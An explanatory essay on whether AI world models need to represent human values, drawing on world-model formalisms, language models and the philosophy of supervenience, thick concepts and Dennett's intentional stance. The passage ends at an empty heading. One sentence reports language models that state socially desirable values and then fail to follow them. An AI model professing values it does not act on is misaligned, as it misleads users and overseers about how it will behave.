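# Does a complete model of the world need a model of human values?

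## World models, values and the argument in outline

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a system that represents the state of an environment and predicts how that state changes, usually in response to an action. A robot with a world model can work out that a glass will fall if it opens its gripper, without opening the gripper. Engineers build such models for robots, self-driving cars, games and film, and nearly all of them represent physical things, such as where objects are, how they move and what they look like from another angle. Some researchers think this leaves out a large part of the world. Much of what happens around people happens because somebody cares about something or considers it forbidden, and a model of only objects and motions represents neither. In the strongest version of this view, predicting what people value is a separate capability that neither physical world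 models nor language models provide.

The idea of a world model is older than the field of AI. In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives and pick the best before acting. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea from Craik to SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s that answered questions about toy blocks. It then turns to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who gave up on world models in the late 1980s because "the world is its own best model". Deep learning revived them because a neural network could learn its model from experience instead of having one written by hand. Researchers still disagree about what such a model should contain.

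### How a world model predicts

Technical accounts usually start from a loop in which an agent (a person, robot or program) acts, the action changes the state of the world, and the agent observes the new state and acts again. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from a company that builds 3D world models, defines the state as a complete description of what is happening at a given moment, including every object, position, velocity and property. An observation is only a partial view of the state.

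The transition function, P(s'|s,a), gives the probability of each next state s' from the current state s and the action a. For example, if a mug is at the edge of a table and the action is a nudge with an elbow, the function might assign 0.2 to the mug staying on the table, 0.1 to it falling and surviving, and 0.7 to it falling and breaking (these numbers are invented). To predict further ahead, a program feeds a predicted state back in as the current state and repeats the calculation, and errors accumulate as it does so.

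Because the agent never has the full state, it also needs an observation model O(o|s), the probability of observing o when the state is s. With both functions it can keep a belief b(s), a probability for every state the world might be in, and revise that belief after each step:

b'(s') ∝ O(o|s') · Σ P(s'|s,a) · b(s), summing over all earlier states s.

The sum carries the old belief forward through the transition function, and the factor in front raises the probability of states that fit the new observation. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory treats this rule as central to the whole loop. The rule works for any hidden variable, such as a hairline crack inside the mug or, if the designer includes it in the state, the owner's fondness for the mug.

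The disagreement over whether designers should do so is partly about the meaning of "world". The Shanghai team define a world model as a compressed model of the state transitions of the physical world, built with finite computing resources. They include social systems only as a speculative extension, for small groups with clear rules, and warn that whole societies are "normatively contested". *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, uses a much broader definition that covers physical, digital, scientific and social worlds, with the social world governed by beliefs, goals and norms.

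### What developers are building

Existing systems differ in how they represent the state. Some compress camera images into a short list of learned numbers and predict how the list changes, without generating images. The Dreamer agents, for instance, learn to act by practising inside such imagined sequences. JEPA, a family of designs that follows a proposal by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, predicts an abstract representation of a future scene rather than its pixels. Prediction in this form takes little compute, so an agent can compare many futures. But compression may discard a detail that matters later, and people find a list of numbers hard to inspect.

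Other developers generate video. OpenAI's Sora turns a text description into a clip, and Google DeepMind's Genie 3 produces an environment frame by frame as a user moves through it. The internet supplies an enormous amount of training footage, and the results look convincing, but they can still show impossible physics, and long sequences tend to drift. Others generate 3D scenes that a user can explore. World Labs' Marble creates them from text, images or video. It represents each scene as Gaussian splats, soft coloured blobs that together make up a view from any angle, and adds collision meshes that a physics engine can use to calculate what bumps into what. Such systems keep their geometry consistent but, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* notes, handle changing scenes poorly.

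World Labs divides the field differently, by what a model outputs:

- A renderer outputs observations, in the form of pixels for human eyes. A generated drone shot of a city may look flawless from above and fall apart if someone tries to drive through the streets.
- A simulator outputs states, with geometry and physics that hold up when an architect measures them or a robot trains on them.
- A planner outputs actions. Given an observation and a goal, it selects what the agent should do next.

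These roles fit the mathematics well. A renderer approximates the observation model, a simulator approximates the transition function, and a planner uses predictions to choose actions. One system can play several roles, and World Labs expects them to merge, because a model that captures how a cup sits on a table should be able to draw the cup, predict what a push does to it and guide a hand to pick it up. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (Yue, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model more narrowly, as something that responds to actions without modelling the decisions behind them. Under that definition, a planner uses a world model rather than being one.

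In its essay, World Labs ranks the simulator highest, arguing that language is an abstraction of the world and pixels are a projection of it, whereas "geometry, physics, and dynamics are the world itself". Anyone who thinks that a model of the world also needs a model of human values has to reject that claim or interpret "dynamics" very broadly.

### Language models as world models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), contrasts language models with world models. It acknowledges that newer language models also handle images, audio and video, but argues that most still cannot track a coherent environment over time.

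The blog post *LLMs are world models* rejects the contrast, arguing that written language is also a world, with structure that a model can learn. The text so far is the state, a prompt is an intervention, and each new token produces the next state. A model built from the experience of robots that walk and push things would cover everyday mechanics but be useless for macroeconomics or for advice on leaving a boyfriend. The post is right on the general definition, because P(s'|s,a) doesn't require s to be physical.

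A bolder claim is that a language model also represents the things its text describes. *From Word to World* (2026) tested a version of this claim by having language models predict the next state in five text-based environments. With enough training, the models captured coherent dynamics and were useful to agents. When GPT-4o, an older model, checked its actions against such predictions, its results on WebShop, a simulated online shop, improved by 5.5%. The benefit depended on how complex the environment was and how much of the possible behaviour the training had covered.

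However, Quanta Magazine reported in 2025 that language models seemed to learn "bags of heuristics", disconnected rules of thumb that don't form one consistent picture. Its example was a model that researchers at Harvard and MIT had trained to give directions in Manhattan. The directions were nearly perfect, but performance collapsed when the researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random. That should not have happened if the model had a consistent street map. So a language model is a world model of text, but how far it also models what the text is about varies with the subject and the training, and has to be tested case by case.

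### Rewards, values and norms

A transition function gives the probability that the mug breaks but doesn't rank the outcomes. The standard formalism therefore has a separate reward function, R(s,a), which scores how good an action in a state is for some purpose. A planner looks for the actions with the highest expected total reward, usually giving less weight to later rewards. A laboratory that tests packaging and a firm that moves furniture could use the same transition function for falling crockery with reward functions of opposite sign. A reward function can also count points in a game or measure the distance to a target, so it need not express anyone's values.

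A value is something a person or group cares about and counts as a reason for choosing, admiring or regretting. There are different kinds of value, and an object can rate high on one and low on another. *Value Entanglement* (2026), which examines how language models represent value, treats moral, grammatical and economic value as separate scales. A norm is a shared standard of what is required, permitted or forbidden, and breaking it draws criticism or sanction. The norm against jumping a queue applies even to people who do not care about queues, and a person may treasure a ticket stub that no norm requires them to keep.

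*Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) argues that this difference has skewed the testing of AI systems. Researchers have made good progress on whether models share human moral priorities, but much less on whether models can work out how a norm applies from one context to the next. Norms also appear in the literature on world models, sometimes without comment. *K-PWM* (2026), a technical paper on control, explains the basic idea with a child who expects a scolding after breaking a vase. The child is predicting how a parent will enforce a household rule, not how gravity will act.

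### Two mugs

Suppose a woman owns two mugs from the same factory batch, alike in weight, shape and glaze. She bought one last year. Her father drank his tea from the other, and she kept it when he died. Each mug falls from a table 75 centimetres high, takes about 0.39 seconds to reach the floor and hits it at about 3.8 metres per second. A good physical model predicts the same breakage for both, and a renderer would draw the same footage for both. A planner with instructions to protect crockery would guard them equally.

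The two mugs would have fetched the same price at a jumble sale, but she reacts very differently when each one breaks. She sweeps up the new mug and has forgotten it by lunch. When her father's mug breaks, she kneels to collect the pieces, looks for glue, and perhaps keeps the fragments in a drawer for years, although they can no longer hold tea. If a guest knocked it over, the guest apologises several times, and anyone who remarks that it was only a mug gets a cold look. Most adults could predict these reactions once they knew whose mug it was.

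A model whose state contains only weight, material, shape and position has the same input in both cases, so it must return the same probabilities. This is correct for the fall, but it makes the model worse at predicting the next ten minutes, even if only physical events count, because a hand reaching into a cupboard for glue is a physical event.

### Three meanings of "a model of values"

People who say that an AI system has, or lacks, a model of human values may mean any of three things.

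They may mean that it predicts what people value. Such a system predicts that the woman will grieve over her father's mug and shrug at the other, and we can test the prediction against what she does and says. This kind of system is called a normative world model, meaning a model that predicts what people value, approve of, permit or forbid in a situation. It describes their standards, whether or not those standards are correct.

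They may mean that it judges what is valuable. This is a normative judgement, a verdict on what is good or right, for example that the guest owes her an apology or that she ought to forgive him. Counting opinions does not settle such a question, because most people could be wrong.

Or they may mean that the system has values of its own, in the sense that something steers its choices. A household robot might handle the father's mug with special care. Or it might predict the woman's grief perfectly and still keep stacking both mugs under the frying pan.

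Writers on AI draw these distinctions in different places. *Human-Oriented World Model* (Hou, Mou and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating prediction from action. In its badminton example, a model forecasts how a player's condition will develop under different exercises, and a separate policy weighs the forecasts against the player's goals. *Artificial Persons* (2026), a work of philosophy, treats judging and acting as a single capacity to form one's judgements and constrain one's actions in the light of moral norms. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) grants that an AI agent may represent human values and behave accordingly, but denies that this shows the agent relates to those values as a person does.

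Evidence about a system's own values has to come from its behaviour. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) infers them from language models' answers to large psychological surveys and finds that the models cluster around a narrow, idealised core. Survey answers may be a poor guide, though. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) describes models that state socially desirable values and then fail to follow them in the responses they write.

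### The argument

The case for adding human values to world models runs as follows.

1. A complete model of the world predicts whatever in the world is predictable.
2. The world contains people, and people act on values and norms.
3. So a complete model of the world must represent people's values and norms.
4. Models trained on physical data or on text do not represent them adequately.
5. The missing ability is distinct from the abilities such models already have, and it needs its own data and its own architecture.

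A "complete" model is an ideal, since every real model has limited computing power and leaves most things out. The first three steps concern that ideal, not existing systems. Whether physical data and text fall short is a question about existing systems, and the answer can change with the next one. The last step claims a distinct capability, meaning one that can be present, absent or improved independently of another. A shortfall alone wouldn't establish this, because more of the same data might fix it. The whole argument is about prediction, so a model could meet all its conditions and still judge badly or have no concern for anyone.

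This argument does not come from a single text. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come closest to framing it in terms of completeness. In *Large Emotional World Model*, they hold that a complete world model for human settings must include the emotional causes of what people do. In their example, the same traffic accident ends in cooperation or a quarrel, depending on the driver's mood. Their subject is emotion, which is narrower than value, but their reasoning has the same structure.

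The claim that people's inner states belong in the world model has the most advocates. Fei and Zhao (2026), in *Mental World Modeling*, argue for including beliefs, wants and norms together. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Should Prioritize the Unification of Physical and Social Dynamics*, criticize researchers for building physical and social prediction separately. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), a review, finds that existing world models leave out what it calls "mental laws". Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, reaches the same claim from safety engineering, arguing that a world model meant to veto an AI system's harmful actions has to forecast their effects on human society as well as on objects.

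Worden's criticism of text is that language models lack a stable common ground, meaning the shared facts, including facts about each other's minds, that two people rely on in conversation. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that utility functions, preference orderings and unstructured text all have trouble distinguishing values from other signals, and it calls for "thick models of value" instead. A forum post, *What are the limits of retrospective world models for value*, questions, more tentatively, whether better prediction alone would ever produce human-like motivation. This concerns having values more than predicting them.

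Those who want a dedicated architecture disagree on which one. *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a framework that keeps and updates a record of one individual's mental states. Song and colleagues assembled 10,850 examples of emotional change from television series and short videos. They kept a neural language model at the centre of their system, but added a step that predicts the next emotion before the next state of the scene. Worden wants symbolic AI or conventional software in that role instead because, he argues, nobody can prove anything general about how a large neural network will behave.

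## Can facts about value be read off a complete physical description?

The argument for adding values to world models starts from a complete model, one that predicts everything that can be predicted. In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined such a predictor, an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every particle. Laplace wrote that if it could also do the calculations, nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would know the future as well as the past. Later writers called it Laplace's demon. Quantum physics may limit the demon to probabilities, but that changes little here. The demon knows where every atom in a kitchen will be in ten minutes, but it is much less clear whether it knows that a guest in the kitchen has been rude, or that he ought to apologise.

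### No difference in value without a physical difference

Most philosophers accept that facts about value, such as rudeness, supervene on physical facts. A set of properties A supervenes on a set B when no two things can differ in A without also differing in B, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005). Its example is a perfect forgery, which matches the original painting particle for particle and so must also match it in the arrangement of colours and shapes on the canvas. Whether the forgery must be just as beautiful is more controversial.

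The concept of supervenience first appeared in ethics, as Karen Bennett recounts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (2025). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives a typical example, in which a bank manager wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems impossible that a second embezzlement exactly like it, with the same sum, method, custom ​ers' trust and consequences, could have been innocent.

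The claim has to cover the whole physical world, including its past, rather than one object at a time. The woman's two mugs are alike in themselves, but only her father's matters to her. This difference in value still comes with physical differences, because the mugs have different histories and her brain carries physical traces of her father's mug.

Let P be the complete physical state of a world, including its history, and V all the facts about value in it. Supervenience means that worlds with the same P have the same V, so V = f(P) for some function f. We can think of f as a table with a row for every possible physical world and the facts about value in the right-hand column. The table would be extremely long, since even a toy world with only 300 yes-or-no facts has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A demon could handle a table of any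 length, but supervenience guarantees only that the right-hand column exists, and a person can accept supervenience without knowing any of the entries.

### Jackson's argument

In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), the philosopher Frank Jackson argues that because a full descriptive account of the world fixes the ethical facts, ethical properties are descriptive properties. By "descriptive" he means whatever we can say with words from the "is" side of the is-ought distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives "square", "gold", "beer" and "unequal in income" as examples.

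The argument's only premise is supervenience, the claim that worlds alike in every descriptive respect are also alike ethically. If we write a complete descriptive account of every possible world in which an ethical sentence such as "somebody acted wrongly" is true, and join the accounts with "or", we get a very long sentence, D, that contains no ethical terms. If somebody acted wrongly in a world, D includes that world's description, so D is true there. Conversely, if D is true in a world, that world is descriptively identical to one in which somebody acted wrongly, so by supervenience somebody acted wrongly there too. The ethical sentence and D are therefore true in exactly the same possible worlds.

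Jackson concludes that there is no further ethical property for the ethical sentence to be about. Critics answer that two properties can be distinct even if they go together in every possible world. A triangle with equal sides always has equal angles, but having equal sides seems to be a different property from having equal angles. Jackson considers them a single property under two descriptions.

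Even if he is right, D is little help in finding out what is wrong, because to write it one must already know in which worlds somebody acted wrongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports general agreement that such constructions don't count as moral principles, because they are massively disjunctive, include much irrelevant information and explain nothing. Jackson also starts with more than the demon does, since a descriptive account may mention pain and unequal incomes, whereas the demon starts with particles. To get from particles to ethics, one must also claim that everything descriptive, including people's thoughts and wants, supervenes on the physical, which physicalists accept and others don't.

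### Could an ideal reasoner work out the moral truths?

David Chalmers asks what can be known from a set of truths, instead of what those truths necessitate. The glossary to his *Constructing the World* (2012) defines a sentence S as a priori scrutable from a set of truths C if "if C, then S" can be known without relying on experience. His proposed base for all truths consists of the physical truths, the truths about conscious experience, the reasoner's own place and time, and a clause stating that this is everything. He lists experience separately because he doubts that physics alone settles what anything feels like. On his view, Laplace's demon would therefore need more than the physical facts to work out every truth.

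Whether moral truths follow from the base depends on what moral truths are, and Chalmers tries to show that they follow on any plausible account. Hunt (2020), in *Unscrutable Morality*, sets out the five cases:

- If there are no moral truths, there is nothing to work out.
- If moral claims are true relative to the standards of a speaker or assessor, a reasoner can get them from social facts about those standards.
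- If goodness is identical to some natural property, as water is to H2O, a reasoner can identify it by finding out which property regulates people's moral responses.
- If appreciating moral truths takes certain emotional responses, the ideal reasoner needs "a big heart as well as a big brain".
- If moral truths stay out of reach even after ideal reflection on all the non-moral ones, they are not scrutable. Chalmers finds this view unattractive, because the best reason to believe in moral truths is that we seem to know some.

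That last reply isn't conclusive, because someone could hold that we know moral truths through other moral truths, and never from non-moral truths alone.

Hunt adds two objections. The first is that Chalmers sets out to derive moral truths from the four-part base but actually argues that they follow from non-moral truths in general. These are a much larger set that includes social facts and facts about what people believe and intend, which would also have to be derived from the base. The second concerns the big heart. If moral knowledge requires having the feelings, no one person could have all of it at once, because some emotions, such as joviality and reverence, seem to exclude each other. A reasoner might go through the feelings one at a time, but Hunt thinks this has problems too. The first objection matters more for a predictor, because the demon will have trouble before it gets to ethics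 if beliefs and intentions are hard to derive from facts about particles.

### Hume's gap and Moore's question

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morals move from "is" and "is not" to "ought" without explaining the step. Philosophers have developed this complaint into Hume's Law, the principle that, trivial cases aside, a valid argument for an evaluative conclusion needs at least one evaluative premise. The law doesn't imply that values are unreal, and it could hold even if they were a special kind of fact.

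Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that a description can entail an evaluation, using rudeness as her example. If a remark causes offence by indicating lack of respect, it is rude, and nobody can consistently accept the first claim and deny the second. The first claim seems purely descriptive, yet to call the remark rude is to condemn it. Foot's critics apply the same reasoning to "lewd", a word that many people dislike. An overt sexual display is lewd, and what is lewd is bad in a way, so anyone who agrees that something is an overt sexual display would have to condemn it, but many people who agree don't. The critics say these people must grant at most that the display is "lewd" in some neutral sense, and that the same goes for "rude". This objection doesn't quite refute Foot, because refusing to apply a word to something doesn't change what it is, just as dried plums are still prunes if someone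 refuses to call them that.

G. E. Moore's open question argument, from *Principia Ethica* (1903), is about definitions. If "good" just meant "pleasant", then "this is pleasant, but is it good?" would be as silly a question as "this is pleasant, but is it pleasant?" It isn't silly, and people who understand both words disagree about the answer. Moore thought the same would happen with any definition of goodness in natural terms.

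The usual reply is that an open question may show only that two expressions differ in meaning, even though they refer to the same property. "This is water, but is it H2O?" was once an open question too, and water was H2O all along. Jackson replies more boldly that a correct analysis of a concept can be far from obvious even to people who use the concept well. That is possible, but after a century of attempts, no such definition of "right" is widely accepted.

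Moore accepted supervenience. He wrote in 1922 that if a thing has intrinsic value to some degree, anything exactly like it must have the same degree of intrinsic value. So the physical facts may fix what is valuable even if it can't be deduced from them by logic and definitions. If Hume and Moore are right, the demon needs at least one evaluative premise that physics does not supply. If Jackson is right, it needs to understand moral language as well as an ordinary speaker does, and might learn to do so by studying ordinary speakers.

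### What people value and what is valuable

None of this prevents forecasting, because Hume's Law does not rule out inferring one description from another. "The guest ought to apologise" is a value judgement, but "The woman thinks he ought to apologise, and will go quiet if he doesn't" is a description of the woman.

Facts about what people value are psychological and social facts. If brains and behaviour are entirely physical, these facts depend on physics much as facts about digestion do, which is compatible with almost any view about the nature of goodness. Even someone who agrees with Chalmers that physics leaves out what grief feels like can accept that the demon predicts everything a grieving person says and does. The argument for putting values into world models is about prediction, so it needs only these less controversial facts about what people value.

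Norms need a little more care because they are not just regularities. Suppose everybody in an office takes the lift to the fourth floor and washes up their own cup. A count of behaviour would show two habits without exceptions, but people would mind if somebody left a dirty cup in the sink and not if somebody took the stairs. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2024), in *Normativity*, distinguish normative expectations about what people should do from statistical expectations about what they will do, and point out that a norm presupposes the possibility of breaking it. The demon knows the laws of nature as well as the actual course of events, so it can calculate what would happen if someone did leave the cup. It can predict who will get told off without settling whether the "ought" in a norm reduces to facts about people's preferences and dispositions, which Schmidt and Rakoczy list as an open question.

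The demon describes the world in terms of particles, so someone still has to say which arrangements of particles amount to a person caring about a cup.

### Dennett's Martians

An ideal physicist might never try to translate a physical description into facts about value. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, develops an example he credits to Robert Nozick, in which Martians find us as simple as clever engineers find a thermostat. They see subatomic particles on Wall Street where we see brokers, buildings and bids. They can predict days in advance what ink marks will appear as the closing Dow Jones average, without ever treating anyone as having beliefs or wants.

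In what Dennett calls the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do by finding out what it consists of and calculating from the laws of physics. Human beings mostly use what he calls the intentional stance. We treat someone as a rational agent, work out what they ought to believe and want given their situation, and predict that they will act accordingly. We can't predict the exact words of a politician's speech this way, but we can often predict which side the politician will take.

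Suppose a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict exactly how the broker's fingers move on the telephone and how the broker's vocal cords vibrate. But indefinitely many other finger motions and vibrations, even those of a different person, would have had the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see this, Dennett argues, they have missed a real pattern, which exists whether or not anyone looks for it. He compares them to someone who studies an engine without realising that various devices could serve as its spark plug.

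Dennett then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling, who listen as Mrs Gardner answers the telephone in her kitchen. Her husband is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a large metal vehicle will stop in the drive within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian makes the same prediction after an enormous calculation, which includes the car braking at an intersection five miles away to avoid a collision. The Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian, since the Earthling knew nothing about the intersection.

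Dennett admits that the story has a flaw. A Martian who bets against an Earthling is treating the Earthling as something that believes and wants, and Martians who theorise and communicate must see themselves that way too. So they must have the concepts of belief and desire, even if they might not apply them to us.

The Martians' calculation covers every event. They could even rerun it with different finger movements and find that the market does the same thing each time. They lack only the category "order for 500 shares", which all those movements fall under. Dennett's example is about beliefs and wants, but the same point applies to valuing something. A person who treasures a mug may wrap it in newspaper, keep it on a high shelf or snap at a guest who reaches for it, and these actions have little in common as physical movements.

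This is a problem for the argument that a complete model must represent values. If "predicts whatever is predictable" means predicting every physical event, the Martians' model is complete without a variable for anything people value, so the conclusion doesn't follow, at least for a predictor with unlimited knowledge and computing power. If the phrase means answering every question that has a predictable answer, including "will she mind?", the model also needs the groupings, and the conclusion holds. Advocates of the argument must either adopt this more demanding reading or restrict the argument to limited predictors.

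The pattern also has gaps. People forget, get tired, contradict themselves and deceive themselves, and in some of these cases, according to Dennett, there is no fact about exactly what the person believes or wants. A man who says he values his health but smokes forty cigarettes a day may be such a case. If so, even a complete physical description would not settle exactly how much he values his health, because there would be no fact about it.

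### Cruel, lewd and selfish

Even a predictor that looks for evaluative groupings may have trouble finding their boundaries. The difficulty is clearest with thick concepts, Bernard Williams's name for concepts such as cruel, generous and selfish, which both describe and evaluate. "Bad" is thin, because calling an act bad condemns it but hardly describes it. A selfish act has to involve putting oneself before others, but there are many ways to do that. A person can be selfish with money or attention, and it may be acceptable to benefit oneself at the expense of two people but not seven.

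John McDowell, writing in 1981, imagined an outsider who tries to learn such a concept from a close-knit moral community without any grasp of why its members care about it. The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose a thick concept came apart into a neutral description, which picks out the right cases, and a separate attitude for or against them.
2. Then the outsider could learn the description alone, and sort new cases exactly as the community does, without understanding what the concept is for.
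3. But nobody could anticipate the community's use of the word in that way.
4. So the concept doesn't come apart like that.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, the outsider cannot even imagine sharing the sexual morality behind the word "lewd". They could memorise a list of things people have called lewd and still not know whether the word applied to a new dance. McDowell requires a person to understand the outlook but not to agree with it, just as an atheist can use "blasphemous" accurately.

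Many philosophers explain step 3 by shapelessness, the claim that the things an evaluative word applies to need have nothing in common that anyone could state in non-evaluative terms. Bullying, neglect and a well-timed joke can all be cruel, but there may be no physical feature, or manageable combination of features, that all cruel acts share. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) gives an example from Chinese tradition, in which an elderly man in colourful costume dances in front of his aged parents. A Chinese observer sees filial piety, but a foreigner could watch the performance several times, notice everything the performances have in common, and still not know why that term applies.

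Supervenience and shapelessness are compatible. Every cruel act is cruel because of how things are, and no two situations differ in cruelty alone. A complete physical description therefore fixes which acts are cruel, but there may be no rule that anyone could write in physical terms to pick them out.

Some philosophers accept that the outsider will fail but still think that thick concepts have separable parts. Stephan Burton proposes that "selfish" means roughly "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". The outsider understands "putting oneself first" but doesn't know which instances count as bad. This is nearly as much of a problem for a predictor as McDowell's view, since in both cases the predictor lacks information about what the community considers bad.

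Unlike the outsider, Laplace's demon can predict what the villagers will call lewd by calculating how their mouths will move, without finding anything that the lewd acts share. That looks like a counterexample to step 3, although McDowell could reply that predicting the sound "lewd" is not the same as mastering a concept. The demon succeeds because its description includes the villagers who judge the acts. A predictor with detailed information about the acts but little about the judges couldn't use this method.

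### Must a learnable word follow a pattern?

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, think that shapelessness can't be right. They point out how much moral judgement depends on descriptive information. We learn that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. Then we learn that breaking the promise saved a life, and we change our minds. If we then learn that many more lives were lost as a result, we judge the act wrong again.

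Their main argument is about learning. Children learn a word like "cruel" or "game" from a limited number of examples, then apply it to new cases and mostly agree with everyone else. This would be a miracle if the cases had nothing in common, so they must share something that the learner has picked up on, even if it is enormously complicated and nobody can state it. The shared feature may be a disjunction. If some games have feature F1, others F2 and the rest F3, then all games share the feature of having F1 or F2 or F3.

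The three add that a word applies to something because of what that thing is like. Someone who defends abortion and opposes infanticide has to point to a relevant difference between the two. They argue that if right acts shared no pattern in natural terms, there would be nothing to guide our consistent use of "right".

Tsu defends shapelessness with several replies. If the commonality is simple enough to learn, it is odd that nobody has managed to state it, and if it is too complicated to state, we need an account of how anyone learns it. Competence also has other possible explanations. Eleanor Rosch's experiments suggest that people learn what typical members of a category are like, so they take less time to recognise a robin as a bird than to recognise a penguin as one. John Horty's work on default reasoning suggests that they learn rules with exceptions, such as that birds fly. Neither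 kind of learning requires a feature that all the members share. People also apply "jade" consistently to two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite.

These replies work better against the claim that a word's instances must share a feature than against the claim that they must follow a learnable pattern. Prototypes and rules with exceptions are patterns too, and a statistical learner can pick them up from examples. The word "jade" covers just two minerals, which anybody can memorise. An open-ended list with no descriptive regularities at all would be a problem for Jackson, Pettit and Smith, but Tsu doesn't show that moral words are like that. Neither does McDowell, who claims only that there need be no shape at the lower level.

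Tsu's best reply is that the pattern may lie in us. McDowell, borrowing from Stanley Cavell, describes people as sharing a sense of humour, of outrage and of what is similar to what. People who share these will group the same acts together, however different the acts look to anyone else. This explains how children learn the word even if the acts themselves have no pattern in common. But human beings are part of nature, and their sense of outrage shows in what they say and do, so the pattern may be detectable in the acts and people's reactions taken together, even if it can't be found in the acts alone.

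### A machine trained only on physical data

On any theory, a model trained only on data about falling dishes won't learn what "cruel" means. Even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that cruel acts share a pattern, people in their account learn the word by hearing it applied to particular acts. Without such examples, a model has no reason to group cruel acts together rather than sort acts in countless other ways. A model trained on recordings of people might learn the word, because winces and the sound of someone saying "that was cruel" are physical data too.

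Jackson, Pettit and Smith's view is encouraging for a machine that has those recordings. On their view, the pattern is in the descriptive facts, and human children find it from a finite number of examples. A machine might not find it from the same examples, because any finite set of examples fits endlessly many rules. Philosophers illustrate this with the invented word "grue", which applies to things that look green if examined up to today and blue if examined later. Every green thing seen so far fits "grue" as well as "green". Children may settle on the right rule partly because they start with human reactions, which the machine lacks.

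On McDowell's view, a machine that learns only which acts received which label will apply "cruel" to whatever physically resembles the old cases. It may therefore confuse a friend's teasing with a bully's taunt, since the two can use exactly the same words. To do better, it would have to learn how the people who use the word see things. If it then reliably predicted how they would apply the word to new cases, a follower of McDowell would have to say either that it had grasped the point of the concept or that step 3 was false.

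The two views therefore imply that such a machine will fail in different places. If the acts share a learnable pattern, more labelled examples should keep reducing its errors, even on unfamiliar cases. If the pattern lies in the people who react, a machine that sees only the acts should do well on typical cruelty but keep failing on cases that look nothing like its training examples, even though any insider would recognise them at once as cruel.

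## How purposes decide what a limited model keeps

Laplace's demon and Dennett's Martians can track every particle, so they never have to decide what to leave out. A robot's world model has limited memory and perhaps a fraction of a second for each prediction, so it has to leave out almost everything. For such a model, completeness can only mean keeping whatever matters for some use. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly describes existing models as representing different parts of the world, at different levels of abstraction, depending on what information helps with prediction and decisions. A purpose can determine what a model includes without being represented in it, so a model can be built around what its users want without including a model of their values.

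### A model with room for one bit

Suppose a mug stands on the left or the right of a shelf and is either an heirloom or a spare, with all four combinations equally likely. A household robot can store one bit about the mug, meaning the answer to one yes-or-no question, and has to guess the rest. A wrong guess about position costs 1, because the robot reaches to the wrong side and has to try again. A wrong guess about status costs 10, because the robot may send somebody's father's mug to a jumble sale. (To keep the sums simple, mistaking a spare for an heirloom also costs 10.)

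If the robot stores the position, it guesses the status wrongly half the time, so its expected loss is 0.5 × 10 = 5. If it stores the status, it guesses the position wrongly half the time, so its expected loss is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Storing the status reduces the expected loss to a tenth, even though both bits carry the same amount of information and the two models would score equally if we only counted correct answers.

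If the same shelf were in a warehouse, reaching to the wrong side might knock over a stack of boxes, for a loss of 10, while confusing an heirloom with a spare might mean a loss of 1. Storing the position would then leave an expected loss of 0.5, and storing the status would leave 5. The best model would therefore store the position instead of the status, although the mugs and the probabilities are the same as before.

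The frequency of heirlooms matters as well as the loss from mistaking one for a spare. If only one mug in a hundred is an heirloom, a robot in the original kitchen can guess "spare" every time and lose 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 on average, so it should use its bit for the position. The two uses of the bit are equally good when one mug in twenty is an heirloom. Most kitchens have fewer heirlooms than that, so a designer who minimises average loss may have good reason to ignore them unless the loss from a mistake is far greater than 10.

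### Equal errors with unequal results

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested the same idea with a simulated agent that has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal on an eight-by-eight grid. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter for the task, including the agent's position and whether it is carrying the key. The other six, including a colour and the positions of two drifting objects, are irrelevant. The researchers added noise to a perfect model's predictions to make two flawed models with almost the same total error (0.151 and 0.152). The first had noise only in the irrelevant numbers, and the second had it mostly in the relevant ones. The agent reached the goal 97% of the time with the first model, as often as with the perfect model, and 37% of the time with the second.

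The researchers then kept the grid but changed the task so that the colour determined which of two squares was the goal and which was a hazard. A model with noise on the colour fell from 97% on the old task to 82% on the new one, while a model with similar noise on an irrelevant number stayed at 97%. Like the mug's status, the colour matters a great deal for only some tasks.

Leaving out information that looks irrelevant can still make a model fail. Wang and colleagues also trained seven models on recorded data, and the one that left out the irrelevant numbers succeeded only 4% of the time, against 75% for a model trained evenly on everything. The smaller model's predictions had drifted into situations unlike those in its training data. Another model, trained on random moves that rarely included picking up the key, never learned what picking it up does. It never reached the goal, although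 its average errors looked small. The researchers knew which numbers mattered because they had built the grid, and their attempt to estimate this from data failed. A designer who wants a model to keep what matters to people would face the same difficulty in a much larger world.

### When two models are interchangeable

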